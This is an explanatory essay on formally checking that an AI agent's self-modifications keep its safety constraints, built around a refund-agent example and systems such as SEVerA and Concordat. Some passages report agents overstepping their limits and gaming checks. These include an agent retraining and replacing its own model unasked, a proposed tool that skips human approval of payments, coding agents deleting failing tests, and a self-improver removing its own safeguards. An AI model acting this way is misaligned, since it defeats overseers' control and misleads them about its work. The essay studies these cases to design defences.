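# Checking that safety constraints survive an agent's modifications of itself

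## What it would mean for a modified agent to keep its constraints

An AI agent is a language model together with the prompts, configuration, tools, memory and code through which it acts. Some agents can now edit these parts of themselves. An edit that makes an agent faster or more capable can also remove a safety rule that the earlier version obeyed, and the people who deploy such agents want to know this before the edit takes effect. Computer scientists have worked for decades on the closely related problem of when one program may replace another, and they have defined two relations that help answer it. Refinement holds when every behaviour of the new program is one that the old program, or its specification, allowed. Substitutability holds when everything that users could rely on in the old program is still true of the new one. Researchers disagree about how far either relation applies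 to an agent that rewrites itself.

Consider an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. Its rule is to verify the customer's identity, propose a refund, get a human's approval, and then pay the refund. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), which describes a Python library for holding agents to rules of this kind, gives the example from which this one is adapted. Suppose the agent finds in its logs that customers wait hours for approval of refunds of a few dollars, and proposes a new tool for itself, `instant_refund`, which pays any sum under $20 immediately. The proposal isn't malicious, and customer satisfaction would probably go up, but the tool would let money leave the shop without a human's approval, which the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose the agent also proposes `order_lookup`, which reads a customer's past purchases so that the agent can propose the right amount. A useful check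 would block `instant_refund` and allow `order_lookup`.

The predecessor is the agent before a proposed change, and the candidate is the agent that would result from it. A constraint is any rule about what the agent may, must or must not do.

### What an agent consists of, and what it can rewrite

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and Σ is everything around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or harness. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop, the available tools and stored procedures ("skills"), the assembly of each input to the model, the memory, the shortening of overlong histories, the scheduling of subtasks, and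 an infrastructure layer with sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs.

The refund rule could be in several of these places. According to Sikaroudi, almost every deployed agent framework keeps such a rule as a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. It could also be a few lines of code in the loop that block calls to the payment tool until an approval arrives, or a permission in the infrastructure layer. All of these are part of the harness, so an agent that can edit its whole harness can also edit the rule, unless someone has blocked changes to that part.

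Wei and colleagues also distinguish edits to the model's input (instructions, stored experience, the order of steps in a task) from edits to executable parts such as tool code and control logic. A program analyser can trace what a changed line of Python will do, but the effect of a changed sentence in a prompt depends on how the model responds to it.

Working systems already make edits of both kinds. *Live-SWE-Agent*, a software agent from 2025, changes its own tools during a job, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a growing archive of coding agents that descend from one another through code rewrites. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes both. ELITE, built by Ren and colleagues, examines its own source code, writes several alternative improvements, and merges the compatible ones into a successor. Its solve rate rose from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from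 SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering problems. A successor takes over if it passes fixed tests: the code must compile and import, the required interfaces must be present, the edit must stay within its permitted scope, and the tool calls and main loop must run. These tests establish that the new agent works as a program, but they could not detect whether it still waits for approval before paying.

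Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor ELITE changes the model's weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being asked.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorts recent systems by the layer they rewrite and finds that, whatever the layer, they accept a change if the model itself judges it useful or a single overall score goes up. Such a score reflects a constraint only if someone has built the constraint into it. `instant_refund`, for example, would do very well on a score for resolved complaints. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly treat an update's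 local success as evidence that it is useful, not as permission to reuse it more widely. They write that someone has to check safety when the agent adopts the update and again when the updated agent acts on it.

### Traces, safety and liveness

Before anyone can check a constraint, they have to settle what counts as behaviour. The usual unit is the trace, the sequence of observable actions in one run. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, obtain it by writing a run as an alternating list of states and actions, then deleting the states and every internal action. The refund agent's reasoning and its reads of its own memory are internal. What remains of a successful run is

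verify, propose, approve, refund

and a run in which the identity check fails leaves only a failed verification and a denial.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of executions. A program has the property if every execution it can produce is in the set. The paper defines executions as infinite sequences of states, where a run that stops counts as repeating its last state forever, but the same idea applies to sequences of actions. A constraint of this kind is a trace property, which means one can check whether a trace complies by looking at that trace alone. An example is "No refund without an earlier approval."

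It is also a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. The formal definition turns on a point of no return. Write σᵢ for the first i steps of a trace σ. Then φ is a safety property if

σ ∉ φ ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ φ.

In the trace "verify, refund", the second action sends money out without approval, and nothing that happens afterwards, including a late approval, makes the trace acceptable again. So every breach of a safety property shows up in some finite stretch of a log.

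A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, φ is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has a continuation β with αβ ∈ φ. An example is "every proposed refund eventually gets a decision". A proposal that has been waiting for three weeks has not violated this property, since the decision may come tomorrow, so no finite log is enough to prove a breach. Adding a deadline, such as 24 hours, makes it a safety property if the trace records time, because any breach then happens at an identifiable moment.

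Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the requirement "every proposal gets a decision, and no money moves before an approval", the first clause is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. A person checking the agent needs a different argument for each, showing that no step leaves the permitted region for safety and that the agent cannot put off the required event forever for liveness.

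### Specification, refinement and simulation

A specification, as *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) uses the term, is a set of permitted behaviours and concerns only what is visible from outside. System S₁ implements, or refines, S₂ if every externally visible behaviour that S₁ allows is also one that S₂ allows. Jim Saxe illustrates this in a short review printed with the report. A client orders a circuit and receives a brick of epoxy with the right number of wires, but the maker has put a different circuit inside. The client can't discover this without breaking the brick open, as long as whatever the brick does on its wires is something the ordered circuit might also have done.

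The refund agent's external behavior consists of its calls to the payment system, its requests to the approver and its messages to customers. Refinement restricts only this behavior, so it allows changes inside the agent, such as a new prompt, a rearranged memory or even a different model.

Abadi and Lamport observe that nobody can say whether a register holding a string of bits implements a specification about the integer −3 until someone has said how to read the bits as a number. An agent's tools raise the same difficulty. If a candidate sends money through a tool with a new name, `issue_credit`, a person has to decide that using it counts as a refund before the comparison is meaningful.

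Checking refinement directly requires reasoning about whole runs, and there may be infinitely many of them. Simulation compares single steps instead. Larsen, Schilling and Srba explain simulation as an imitation game in *Simulation Relations and Applications in Formal Methods*. One player makes a move in the candidate, and the second player must answer with the same action in the predecessor. If the second player can always answer, the predecessor simulates the candidate, so every trace of the candidate is also a trace of the predecessor.

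Suppose a candidate splits the identity check into two internal steps, fetching the customer's record and comparing it with the document supplied. The imitator pairs both "waiting for a customer" and "record fetched" with the predecessor's starting state. When the candidate fetches the record, the predecessor makes no move, which is allowed in Lynch and Vaandrager's version of the game with internal actions. When the candidate completes the verification, so does the predecessor, and their moves match from then on. Against `instant_refund`, the imitator loses immediately, because the candidate pays a refund from its starting state and the predecessor has no such move from its own.

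Simulation also takes less computation to check. Larsen and colleagues report algorithms whose running time grows with m × n for a system with n states and m transitions. Deciding whether two systems have the same traces is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists expect such problems to need exponential time. But simulation can fail where refinement holds. Abadi and Lamport describe two systems that each display ten arbitrary values. The first picks all ten before showing any, and the second picks each value as it shows it. Their visible behaviour is identical, but no mapping turns the states of the second system into states of the first, because the first system's memory already contains values that the second has not yet picked. Adding bookkeeping variables that don't change the system's visible behaviour makes a mapping possible under conditions that Abadi and Lamport set out.

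### Substitutability

Refinement limits what a system may do but does not specify what it must keep doing. As Larsen and colleagues point out, an implementation stuck in its initial state, unable to do anything, therefore passes the simulation test against any specification. One remedy they describe is to mark some steps of the specification as "must" steps, which every implementation has to keep, and the others as "may" steps, which are optional. A specification could then allow a vending machine to drop tea from its menu but not coffee.

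*A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) asks when a program that uses objects of one type can be given objects of another type instead, a property called substitutability. A type here is roughly a kind of object with a fixed set of operations. A stack and a queue can both have a `put` and a `get`, but a program written for a stack will still go wrong with a queue, so matching the names of the operations is not enough. The paper's subtype requirement is that if φ(x) is provable about objects x of type T, then φ(y) should be true for objects y of any subtype S of T. The paper also gives rules that imply this requirement, and they carry over to the refund agent quite directly.

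A precondition is what must be true before someone may call an operation. The subtype may not strengthen it, so the old precondition must imply the new one. If anyone with a verified identity could ask the predecessor for a proposal, a candidate that serves only loyalty programme members breaks this rule.

A postcondition is what the operation guarantees afterwards. The subtype may not weaken it, so the new postcondition must imply the old one. If `refund` used to return cash to the customer's card, a candidate that sometimes pays in store credit fails. The subtype may narrow the guarantee, however. Liskov and Wing give the example of a bag whose `get` returns any element and a stack whose `pop` returns the latest one. The stack qualifies because the latest element is one of those the bag could return.

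A subtype must also preserve history constraints, which relate any earlier state to any later one. Suppose the refund agent's history constraint is that the amount does not change once a human has approved it, and a candidate adds one tool, `edit_amount`, while leaving every old operation untouched. A manager approves $15, another process uses the new tool to change the amount to $150, and `refund` pays the amount on file, as before. The shop has lost $135, although all the preconditions and postconditions of the old operations still hold. Liskov and Wing saw that extra operations matter when several users share an object, because users who know only the old type are still affected by them. Most earlier definitions had ignored extra operations on the ground that users of the old type never call them.

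They also offer an alternative to writing down history constraints, which is to explain each new operation as a program made of old ones. Replacing the top of a stack is a `pop` followed by a `push`, so it introduces nothing new. `order_lookup` changes no state, so its explanation is the empty program. `instant_refund` has no explanation, because no sequence of the predecessor's operations leads to a payment without human approval.

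All of this depends on how much the specification requires. If the specification of `verify` required only a yes-or-no answer, a version that always answers "no" would meet it. Liskov and Wing also cover only safety properties, not liveness, so a shop that relies on eventually getting an answer needs more than their rules.

### Three obligations

"The modified agent still satisfies every constraint of the original" could therefore mean any of the following.

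1. **Constraint preservation.** For every listed constraint φ, the candidate satisfies φ.
2. **Trace inclusion.** Traces(candidate) ⊆ Traces(predecessor).
3. **Substitutability.** The candidate can replace the predecessor in every context its users rely on.

People easily confuse these, but they give different answers even for ordinary changes. Suppose the only listed constraint is the four-step refund rule, and add to the two proposals a third candidate whose identity check has a bug that makes it fail every customer.

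| Change to the refund agent | Constraint preservation | Trace inclusion | Substitutability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `instant_refund` | no | no | no |
| `order_lookup`, read-only | yes | no | yes |
| Identity check that fails everyone | yes | yes | no |

The agent with the broken identity check never approves a payment, so it makes no improper ones. Each of its traces is a failed verification followed by a denial, which the predecessor also sometimes produced. It therefore satisfies both constraint preservation and trace inclusion, even though it is useless to the shop.

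For trace properties, trace inclusion delivers constraint preservation. If the predecessor satisfied φ, the proof takes two lines:

Traces(predecessor) ⊆ φ, since the predecessor satisfied φ.
Traces(candidate) ⊆ Traces(predecessor) ⊆ φ, so the candidate satisfies φ.

Trace inclusion is attractive because the argument holds for any trace property φ. The successor therefore keeps every trace property that its predecessor had, including those that nobody thought to list. This includes liveness properties, provided that the traces are complete runs and not just their finite beginnings. Trace inclusion does not in general preserve hyperproperties, which constrain the whole set of traces at once.

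The proviso about the predecessor matters more for agents than for ordinary programs. Sikaroudi tested an airline-booking agent whose prompt told it to get an explicit "yes" before any change, with simulated customers who pushed it to hurry up. Running on the model Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent made changes without that "yes" in 29 of 128 runs. A candidate that only has to stay within this predecessor's traces could do the same and still pass. A language model also usually picks its next words at random from a probability distribution, so the set of things it could conceivably do is enormous, and showing that a candidate stays within that set may prove very little. Both are reasons to compare the candidate with a specification of what the predecessor was supposed to do, where one exists, rather than with the predecessor itself.

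Trace inclusion is not necessary for constraint preservation. For example, the candidate with the `order_lookup` tool can produce the trace "verify, order_lookup, propose, approve, refund". The refund rule holds on that trace, but the predecessor could not have produced it because it did not have the tool. Taken literally, trace inclusion forbids every new ability, so it is a strange requirement for a system like ELITE, whose purpose is to produce working fixes where the earlier version did not.

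Practical checks therefore compare only the actions that matter for safety. They delete every action outside a chosen set A from each trace, then require each reduced candidate trace to match some reduced predecessor trace. The proof still holds if φ depends only on the actions in A. For any candidate trace t, there is a predecessor trace u with the same reduced form. Since u satisfies φ, and φ depends only on that form, t satisfies φ too. If A contains verification, proposal, approval and refund, the trace with `order_lookup` reduces to the familiar four steps and passes.

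Sikaroudi takes this approach in the Concordat library, which compares a modified agent's protocol with the original's after hiding the new steps. The library rejects a refund agent with an `instant_refund` tool, and its error message lists the verification, proposal and approval steps that the tool skips. The library does not require the new agent to offer every choice the old one offered, so passing the check does not establish substitutability.

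A poor choice of A can make such a check fail without anyone noticing. `instant_refund` is a new action, so hiding all new actions would hide this violation along with the harmless additions. Concordat catches it because it also compares states by name, and the tool reaches the state `refunded` by a route that the original does not allow. A tool that paid out money and put the agent in a state with a new name could go undetected, so someone has to identify which tools pay out money, whatever they are called.

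### Four positions

Researchers disagree about what should be verified in a self-modifying agent and what evidence is enough. One approach is to prove that each modification is acceptable before adopting it. In *SEVerA* (2026), a language model writes agent programs, and a built-in verifier accepts only those that meet the user's specification. Another approach is to let the agent change freely and verify the fixed boundary through which all its actions must pass. *Containment Verification* (2026) does this with a theorem that holds whatever actions the model chooses. Some researchers would accept changes on statistical evidence. Instead of requiring proof, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. Others hold that no general guarantee exists. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence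 (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) supports this position with undecidability results, which show that no algorithm can correctly answer, in every case, certain questions about how one version of an unrestricted self-modifying program relates to the next.

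## The case for proving every modification before it is adopted

Suppose the shop tests a modified refund agent on a thousand recorded conversations, and the agent never pays without approval in any of them. The shop now knows how the agent behaved in those conversations, but much less about how it would respond to a customer who pastes a forged approval into the chat or asks for two refunds in one message, if no recorded customer did either. A proof that the agent never pays without approval covers these cases too, because it shows, from a description of the agent, that the constraint holds for every possible input.

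Proof matters more when the candidate modification comes from a search for higher scores. Such a search tries many variants and keeps those that do well on the tests, so if there is a way to pass the tests without doing the task, the search may well find it. *SEVerA* cites coding agents that deleted failing tests instead of fixing the bugs behind them. A candidate cannot get past a sound proof checker this way, although it can still exploit a badly chosen theorem.

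Requiring a proof for every modification also errs on the side of caution. If nobody finds a proof, the existing version of the agent stays in place, and the developers lose a possible improvement but keep whatever safety that version had.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, took this idea as far as it goes. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside and systematically tries out small programs that write proofs. The proofs begin from axioms about the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the environment, the rewards and the utility function, which is the quantity the machine has to maximise. A typical utility function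 is the expected sum of all rewards r from now until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the complete state of the machine, code included, and Env is the state of the environment.

The proof searcher produces pairs. Each pair consists of a program called `switchprog`, which would carry out a rewrite, and an attempted proof that running it is a good idea. Only six built-in instructions can affect the proof, and none of them can insert a theorem that doesn't follow from the axioms or from what the machine has observed of its own state. One of the six, `check()`, looks at the last line of the proof to see whether it has the form

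u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

If it does, and t₁ has not yet passed, `check()` sets a bit, waits for t₁ and hands control to `switchprog`. The machine has no other way to start a rewrite.

A machine that doesn't switch goes on searching and might find a better rewrite later, and the right-hand side of this inequality includes that possibility. To prove the inequality, the machine therefore has to prove that switching now beats waiting for any later alternative. Schmidhuber calls this result the global optimality theorem. The left-hand side, the expected rewards after a switch, depends on everything the new program will do, including its own later rewrites. When people asked Schmidhuber what prevents the second or third rewrite from being destructive, he answered that the proof for the first rewrite already had to take the later ones into account.

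However, the theorem is about expected utility, which protects a constraint only if the utility function includes it. A Gödel machine that earned points only for resolving complaints would adopt `instant_refund` as soon as it could prove that faster payments resolve more complaints. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a chief executive who tells a powerful AI to maximise the company's profits. The AI would commit harmful acts whenever it could find a way to avoid the legal consequences, and Hibbard concludes that its instructions must explicitly include any social norms it is supposed to respect.

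Adding the constraint to the utility function as a penalty only partly solves the problem. Say the agent gains one point for each complaint it resolves and loses 50 for each payment made without approval. A rewrite that resolves 200 more complaints a month but makes one unapproved payment still gains 150 points, so the agent would adopt it. If the penalty is infinite, and both the current version and the rewrite have any chance of making an unapproved payment, both have an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent can't rank them. A constraint that must hold without exception works better as a separate theorem, which the agent has to prove in addition to any claim about usefulness.

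The design also allows the machine to remove its own safeguards. Schmidhuber lets the machine change its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one. He also describes environments where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, and there the machine may delete its proof searcher. This freedom is a drawback for developers who want the same check to apply to the hundredth modification.

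The machine also has to pass up improvements that it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, any nontrivial property of what they compute. Schmidhuber replies that a real machine meets a limited number of events in its life, so results about infinite classes of functions are mostly beside the point. He adds that comparing two options can be easy even when calculating the value of either is hard. For example, if a small edit doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, it may be simple to prove that the edit is worth the moment it takes. (A separate difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, concerns whether a machine can trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms.)

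As *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) recounts, most later builders of self-improving systems run the modified code and use the results as feedback where proofs of this kind are unavailable. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this too, rather than proving its changes. These builders understandably gave up on the original theorem, which requires axioms about the whole environment and a conclusion about all future rewards, but a proof that the agent never pays without approval needs far less.

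### SEVerA: the same contract for every version

*SEVerA* drops the attempt to prove usefulness and proves only compliance. The user writes a contract with two parts, a condition Φ that inputs will satisfy and a condition Ψ that outputs must satisfy. A language model, the planner, then writes an agent program f, and the system accepts it only if a verifier can prove

for all inputs x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x)).

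The planner writes in a restricted form of Dafny, a programming language that comes with a verifier. If the proof fails, the planner receives the program paths that caused the failure and tries again. If it succeeds, the system runs the program on training examples, scores it, and passes the low-scoring runs back to the planner, which writes the next version. The verifier checks each version against the same contract, not against earlier versions, so the proof holds however much the program has changed.

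Proving a modification is hard because the agent program calls a language model, and nobody can prove what the model will return. *SEVerA* therefore forbids direct calls and requires the planner to wrap each call in a guard with its own small contract.

1. An ordinary function builds a prompt from the inputs.
2. The model returns an answer, and a checker evaluates the contract on it.
3. If the answer satisfies the contract, the call returns it.
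4. If not, the clauses that failed go into the next prompt and the model tries again, up to five times in the experiments.
5. If every attempt fails, the call returns the output of a fallback, a program without any model in it, which the verifier has already proved to satisfy the contract.

Statisticians call steps 2 to 4 rejection sampling. They work only if a computer can evaluate the contract on a single answer, so *SEVerA* limits these contracts to formulas without "for all" or "there exists", built from functions that a computer can run. For example, a contract can require that a text parse as a valid program, but it can't require that customers never complain about the text.

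A guarded call returns either an answer that passed the checker or the fallback's output. In the first case, the call keeps its contract because the checker is correct. In the second, it does so because the verifier proved in advance that the fallback's output satisfies the contract. Neither case depends on the model's weights, so the contract holds whatever the weights are, including after fine-tuning changes them to improve performance. It would hold even if someone replaced the model with a generator of random characters, though the agent would then use its fallback almost all the time. The verifier then treats the contracts of the individual calls as known facts when it proves the contract of the whole program.

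The experiments included two kinds of task that bear directly on constraints. In one, program verification, the agent receives a Dafny program and must add annotations, such as statements that stay true throughout a loop, so that it passes Dafny's verifier. The contract requires that the output still parses and that the agent has changed only annotations. HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench are collections of such problems.

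The other task is τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a retailer or an airline under rules about refunds, booking changes and identity checks. The contract applies to each batch of tool calls. Before a batch runs, a checker looks at the calls the agent has already made and determines whether the new ones comply with the policy. A safety property can only fail at some identifiable step, so blocking every bad step keeps the whole trace within the rules. The fallback hands the conversation to a human.

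The table compares the model alone, the same search for better agents without the constraints, and the full system. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 for program verification and the much smaller Qwen3-8B for τ²-bench.

| Task | Violations, model alone | Violations, search without constraints | Violations, *SEVerA* | Success, search without constraints | Success, *SEVerA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
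| HumanEvalDafny | 8.1% | 5.1% | 0% | 84.8% | 97.0% |
| DafnyBench | 10.3% | 7.9% | 0% | 79.2% | 89.1% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 76.3% | 10.3% | 0% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 68.4% | 25.5% | 0% | 44.7% | 52.6% |

The theorem predicts the zero violation counts, since the checker that counts violations is also part of the guard. The success rates are more informative. The constrained agent did better in all four cases, even though constraints might be expected to make an agent less capable. A planner with access to the contract can write components that target particular failures. On τ²-bench, for instance, it wrote one that identifies the rejected tool call and lists the lookups the model should do first.

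Some of this compliance came from the fallback, which produced the final output in 15.6% of retail cases and 21.6% of airline cases. For a real airline, that would mean passing about a fifth of the work to staff. An agent that always used the fallback would succeed only about 5% of the time, so the fallback explains little of the improvement. Almost half of the customers' tasks still failed, which the contract allows because it covers only which actions are permitted, not how well the agent does its job.

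The claim that the guarantee survives fine-tuning has been tested less in practice. The team could not fine-tune Claude, because its weights are not public, and found fine-tuning on the long conversations of τ²-bench too expensive. Among the tasks that use language models, they therefore tested fine-tuning only on school mathematics problems, where it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations. The contract for those problems required only that each answer be a well-formed expression.

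All of this depends on assumptions that the system does not check. It assumes that the tool descriptions and the program that translates verified Dafny code into Python are correct. It also relies on axioms that people supply, including the axiom that handing a conversation to a human always complies with the policy. If an airline's policy forbade handing over a customer before an identity check, the fallback would break that rule and the verifier would still approve the agent.

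### Concordat: comparing a new agent with its parent

Sikaroudi's Concordat library uses the original agent as the standard instead of a separate contract. A developer writes the agent as a Python class. For each tool, the developer declares the state in which the agent may use it and the states that using it can lead to. These declarations form a protocol. The refund agent's protocol is short.

| State | Action | Next state |
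|---|---|---|
| `start` | `verify_identity` | `verified` or `denied` |
| `verified` | `propose_refund` | `awaiting_approval` |
| `awaiting_approval` | `approve_refund` (a human decides) | `refunded` or `denied` |

The final states are `refunded` and `denied`. This version has no separate payment step, because the human's approval takes the agent straight to `refunded`.

When someone defines a new agent as a subclass of this one, the library compares the two protocols. Call the parent's protocol P and the child's C. Then C safely refines P if it meets two conditions:

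- Every final state of C is also a final state of P.
- Take any finite run of C and erase the actions that P doesn't have. What remains is a sequence of actions that P allows, and whenever C enters a state that P also has, P could be in that state at the same point.

The library also insists that a step which only a human could take in the parent remains a human step in the child.

Because a protocol with loops has infinitely many runs, the library explores pairs (q, K) rather than individual runs. Here q is the child's current state, and K is the set of states the parent could be in after the same shared actions. The library begins with both protocols in their starting states and follows every transition of the child according to three rules.

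- If the parent has the action too, replace K with all the states the parent could reach by taking that action from some state in K. If there are none, reject the child.
- If the action is new, leave K as it is.
- If the child has now entered a state that the parent also has, that state must be in K, and K shrinks to that state alone. Otherwise, reject the child.

There are finitely many states and therefore finitely many pairs, so the walk always ends. It goes breadth-first, visiting everything one step from the start before anything two steps away.

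A child might have to look up the customer's order before it proposes a refund amount. Its new action, `order_lookup`, leads from `verified` to a new state, `order_checked`, and `propose_refund` is now available only from `order_checked`.

| Child's action | K after the action | New pair (q, K) |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | {`start`} | (`start`, {`start`}) |
| `verify_identity`, success | {`verified`, `denied`} | (`verified`, {`verified`}) |
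| `verify_identity`, failure | {`verified`, `denied`} | (`denied`, {`denied`}) |
| `order_lookup` | {`verified`} | (`order_checked`, {`verified`}) |
| `propose_refund` | {`awaiting_approval`} | (`awaiting_approval`, {`awaiting_approval`}) |
| `approve_refund`, approved | {`refunded`, `denied`} | (`refunded`, {`refunded`}) |
| `approve_refund`, rejected | {`refunded`, `denied`} | (`denied`, {`denied`}) |

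In the `order_lookup` row, the child has moved to a state that the parent doesn't have, while the parent is still in `verified`. This causes no problem because the parent can do `propose_refund` from `verified`. No rule fails, the final states match, and a human still approves, so the library accepts the child.

`FastRefundAgent`, Sikaroudi's subclass with the `instant_refund` tool, goes directly from `start` to `refunded`. The walk begins at (`start`, {`start`}). The action is new, so K remains {`start`}, but the child has entered `refunded`, a parent state that is not in K. The library therefore rejects the class after one step.

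K is a set because an action can have several outcomes, and this leaves a gap in the definition. Suppose that in a child, `verify_identity` always leads to a new state, `id_checked`, whether the check succeeded or failed, and that `propose_refund` is available from there. After the first action K is {`verified`, `denied`}, and it doesn't shrink, because `id_checked` isn't one of the parent's states. The parent can take `propose_refund` from `verified`, so the next K is {`awaiting_approval`} and the walk continues to the end. An agent that checks customers' identity and ignores the result therefore counts as a safe refinement under the definition. A human still has to approve each payment, but impostors' requests now reach that stage. The shop could close the gap by declaring a successful check and a failed check as two different actions. K would then be {`denied`} after a failure, and the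 parent can't propose a refund from there.

The comparison also covers only the declarations. A subclass could declare `order_lookup` as a harmless lookup but write code inside it that pays out money, and the walk would not detect this. Sikaroudi designed the check for a setting where one team writes a compliant base agent and other developers extend it, and the risk is tolerable there. If the check were applied to an agent's modifications of itself, which goes beyond the paper, the agent would write both the declarations and the code behind them, so something else would have to confirm that they agree. Someone would also have to prevent the agent from changing the parent class, the library and the function that asks for human approval.

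A result about protocols applies to the agent's behaviour only if the agent follows its protocol. Concordat enforces this at runtime. At each turn, it offers the model only the tools that the current state allows, and it blocks any other call before the tool's code runs. Like *SEVerA*, it is designed for a model that might output anything. Both systems surround the model with ordinary code that limits what its output can do, and their proofs are about that code.

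### Contract or predecessor

The two systems check a candidate against different things, and each choice has a drawback. A fixed contract lets an agent change in any way the contract doesn't mention. *SEVerA*'s planner can reorganise an agent completely between versions, which is useful if the aim is a better agent. But the contract doesn't protect regularities in the agent's behaviour that nobody wrote into it.

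One such regularity in the refund agent is that it pays at most one refund per conversation, because `refunded` is a final state. Suppose a candidate returns to `verified` after each payment, so that a customer with two faulty items needn't start again. A contract that only requires each refund to be approved before it is paid would allow this candidate. Concordat would reject it, because the parent can never be in `verified` after an approval. The rejection prevents a real loss if the shop's fraud controls depend on the limit of one refund, but it blocks a sensible improvement if the limit was an accident. The comparison can't distinguish these cases, so it treats every such accident as a rule.

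Like *SEVerA*, *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses a fixed standard. It describes a runtime for agents with six invariants about their actions, including one that no action can bypass the controls. A machine checked these invariants on a model of the system. The next six releases added memory, parallel tools and finally a loop in which the system changes itself. For each release, the runtime's developers asked whether the original invariants still held without modification.

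By contrast, *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) applies a simple comparison to code that a language model revises repeatedly. It runs static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, on each new version and the one before. The new version fails if the number of findings, or the estimated risk per thousand lines, rises by more than a set tolerance. This check doesn't require a statement of what the program is for, but it detects only the kinds of weakness that the analysis tools cover.

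*DoppelVet* (2026) offers experimental evidence that judging each update by itself is not enough, because two updates can give a verifier identical evidence and still lead to different safety outcomes. Over ten generations of self-updates, a comparative check before adoption reduced the share of runs that lost safety from 30.39% to 0.43%. The result supports using comparison to catch harmful changes, but DoppelVet does not prove anything about the updates, so it does not show that comparison catches every harmful change.

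An agent's owner can use both standards. The shop might require a proof that every candidate obeys the written refund rule, and send any other change from the predecessor's protocol to a person, who can approve or refuse the second refund per conversation. The contract then covers the constraints that must always hold, and the comparison helps people notice the unwritten ones.

### What proofs cost in 2026

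For small agent programs, *SEVerA*'s results weaken engineers' long-standing objection that formal proofs take too much expert labour for software that changes every week. Its planner needed at most ten attempts to find a program that passed the verifier on each of the language-model tasks. The resulting agents took 18.2 seconds per problem on HumanEvalDafny, compared with 9.8 seconds for the model alone. On τ²-bench, they were slightly faster than the agents produced by the search without constraints.

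Harder proofs have also become cheaper to find. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. By late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude had completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Bailey (2026) reports in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with Claude, with 17 million lines of Lean, had also passed independent verification by then, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

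The theorems that an agent's owner needs are much shallower than these. Proving that no path through a program reaches a payment without an approval takes more routine checking than insight, and a machine can do routine checking quickly. Describing the agent's surroundings may still take a lot of work. A proof about the refund agent depends on axioms about the payment system, the customer database and the approval form, and an automated prover can't determine by reasoning alone whether those axioms are true.

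An owner also shouldn't accept a machine-written proof just because it comes with a certificate. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It recommends tests to run before relying on AI-written Lean code, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet run them systematically. Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness. When an agent supplies the proof for its own modification, the owner should run the proof through a checker that the agent can't edit. Proof-carrying code works in a similar way, with the supplier of a program also supplying a proof that the recipient checks.

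### Someone has to supply the right specification

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is the one that was needed. In the program-verification task, the natural measure of success is whether the annotated program passes Dafny's verifier. On HumanEvalDafny, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone reached 76.8% by that measure, but only 73.7% when the original program also had to be intact. In the cases that account for the difference, the model had altered the program, so the verifier had correctly proved something about the wrong program. *SEVerA* rules this out with a clause that allows changes only to annotations, which people were able to write because they already knew that a model might alter the program.

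Language models can draft specifications as well as proofs, which makes it easier to end up with a specification that is formally valid but rules out almost nothing. "Every refund has an amount" would hold for the original refund agent, `FastRefundAgent` and nearly anything else. *Containment Verification* screens for such specifications with two tests that deliberately damage the proof. In one, the pipeline reduces the proof's central invariant to a bare statement that the data are well formed, and empties the supporting lemmas. If the result still verifies, the specification required almost nothing. In the other, a language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof, and verification has to fail. When a specification passes both tests, its users have some reason to think it distinguishes faithful systems from faulty ones.

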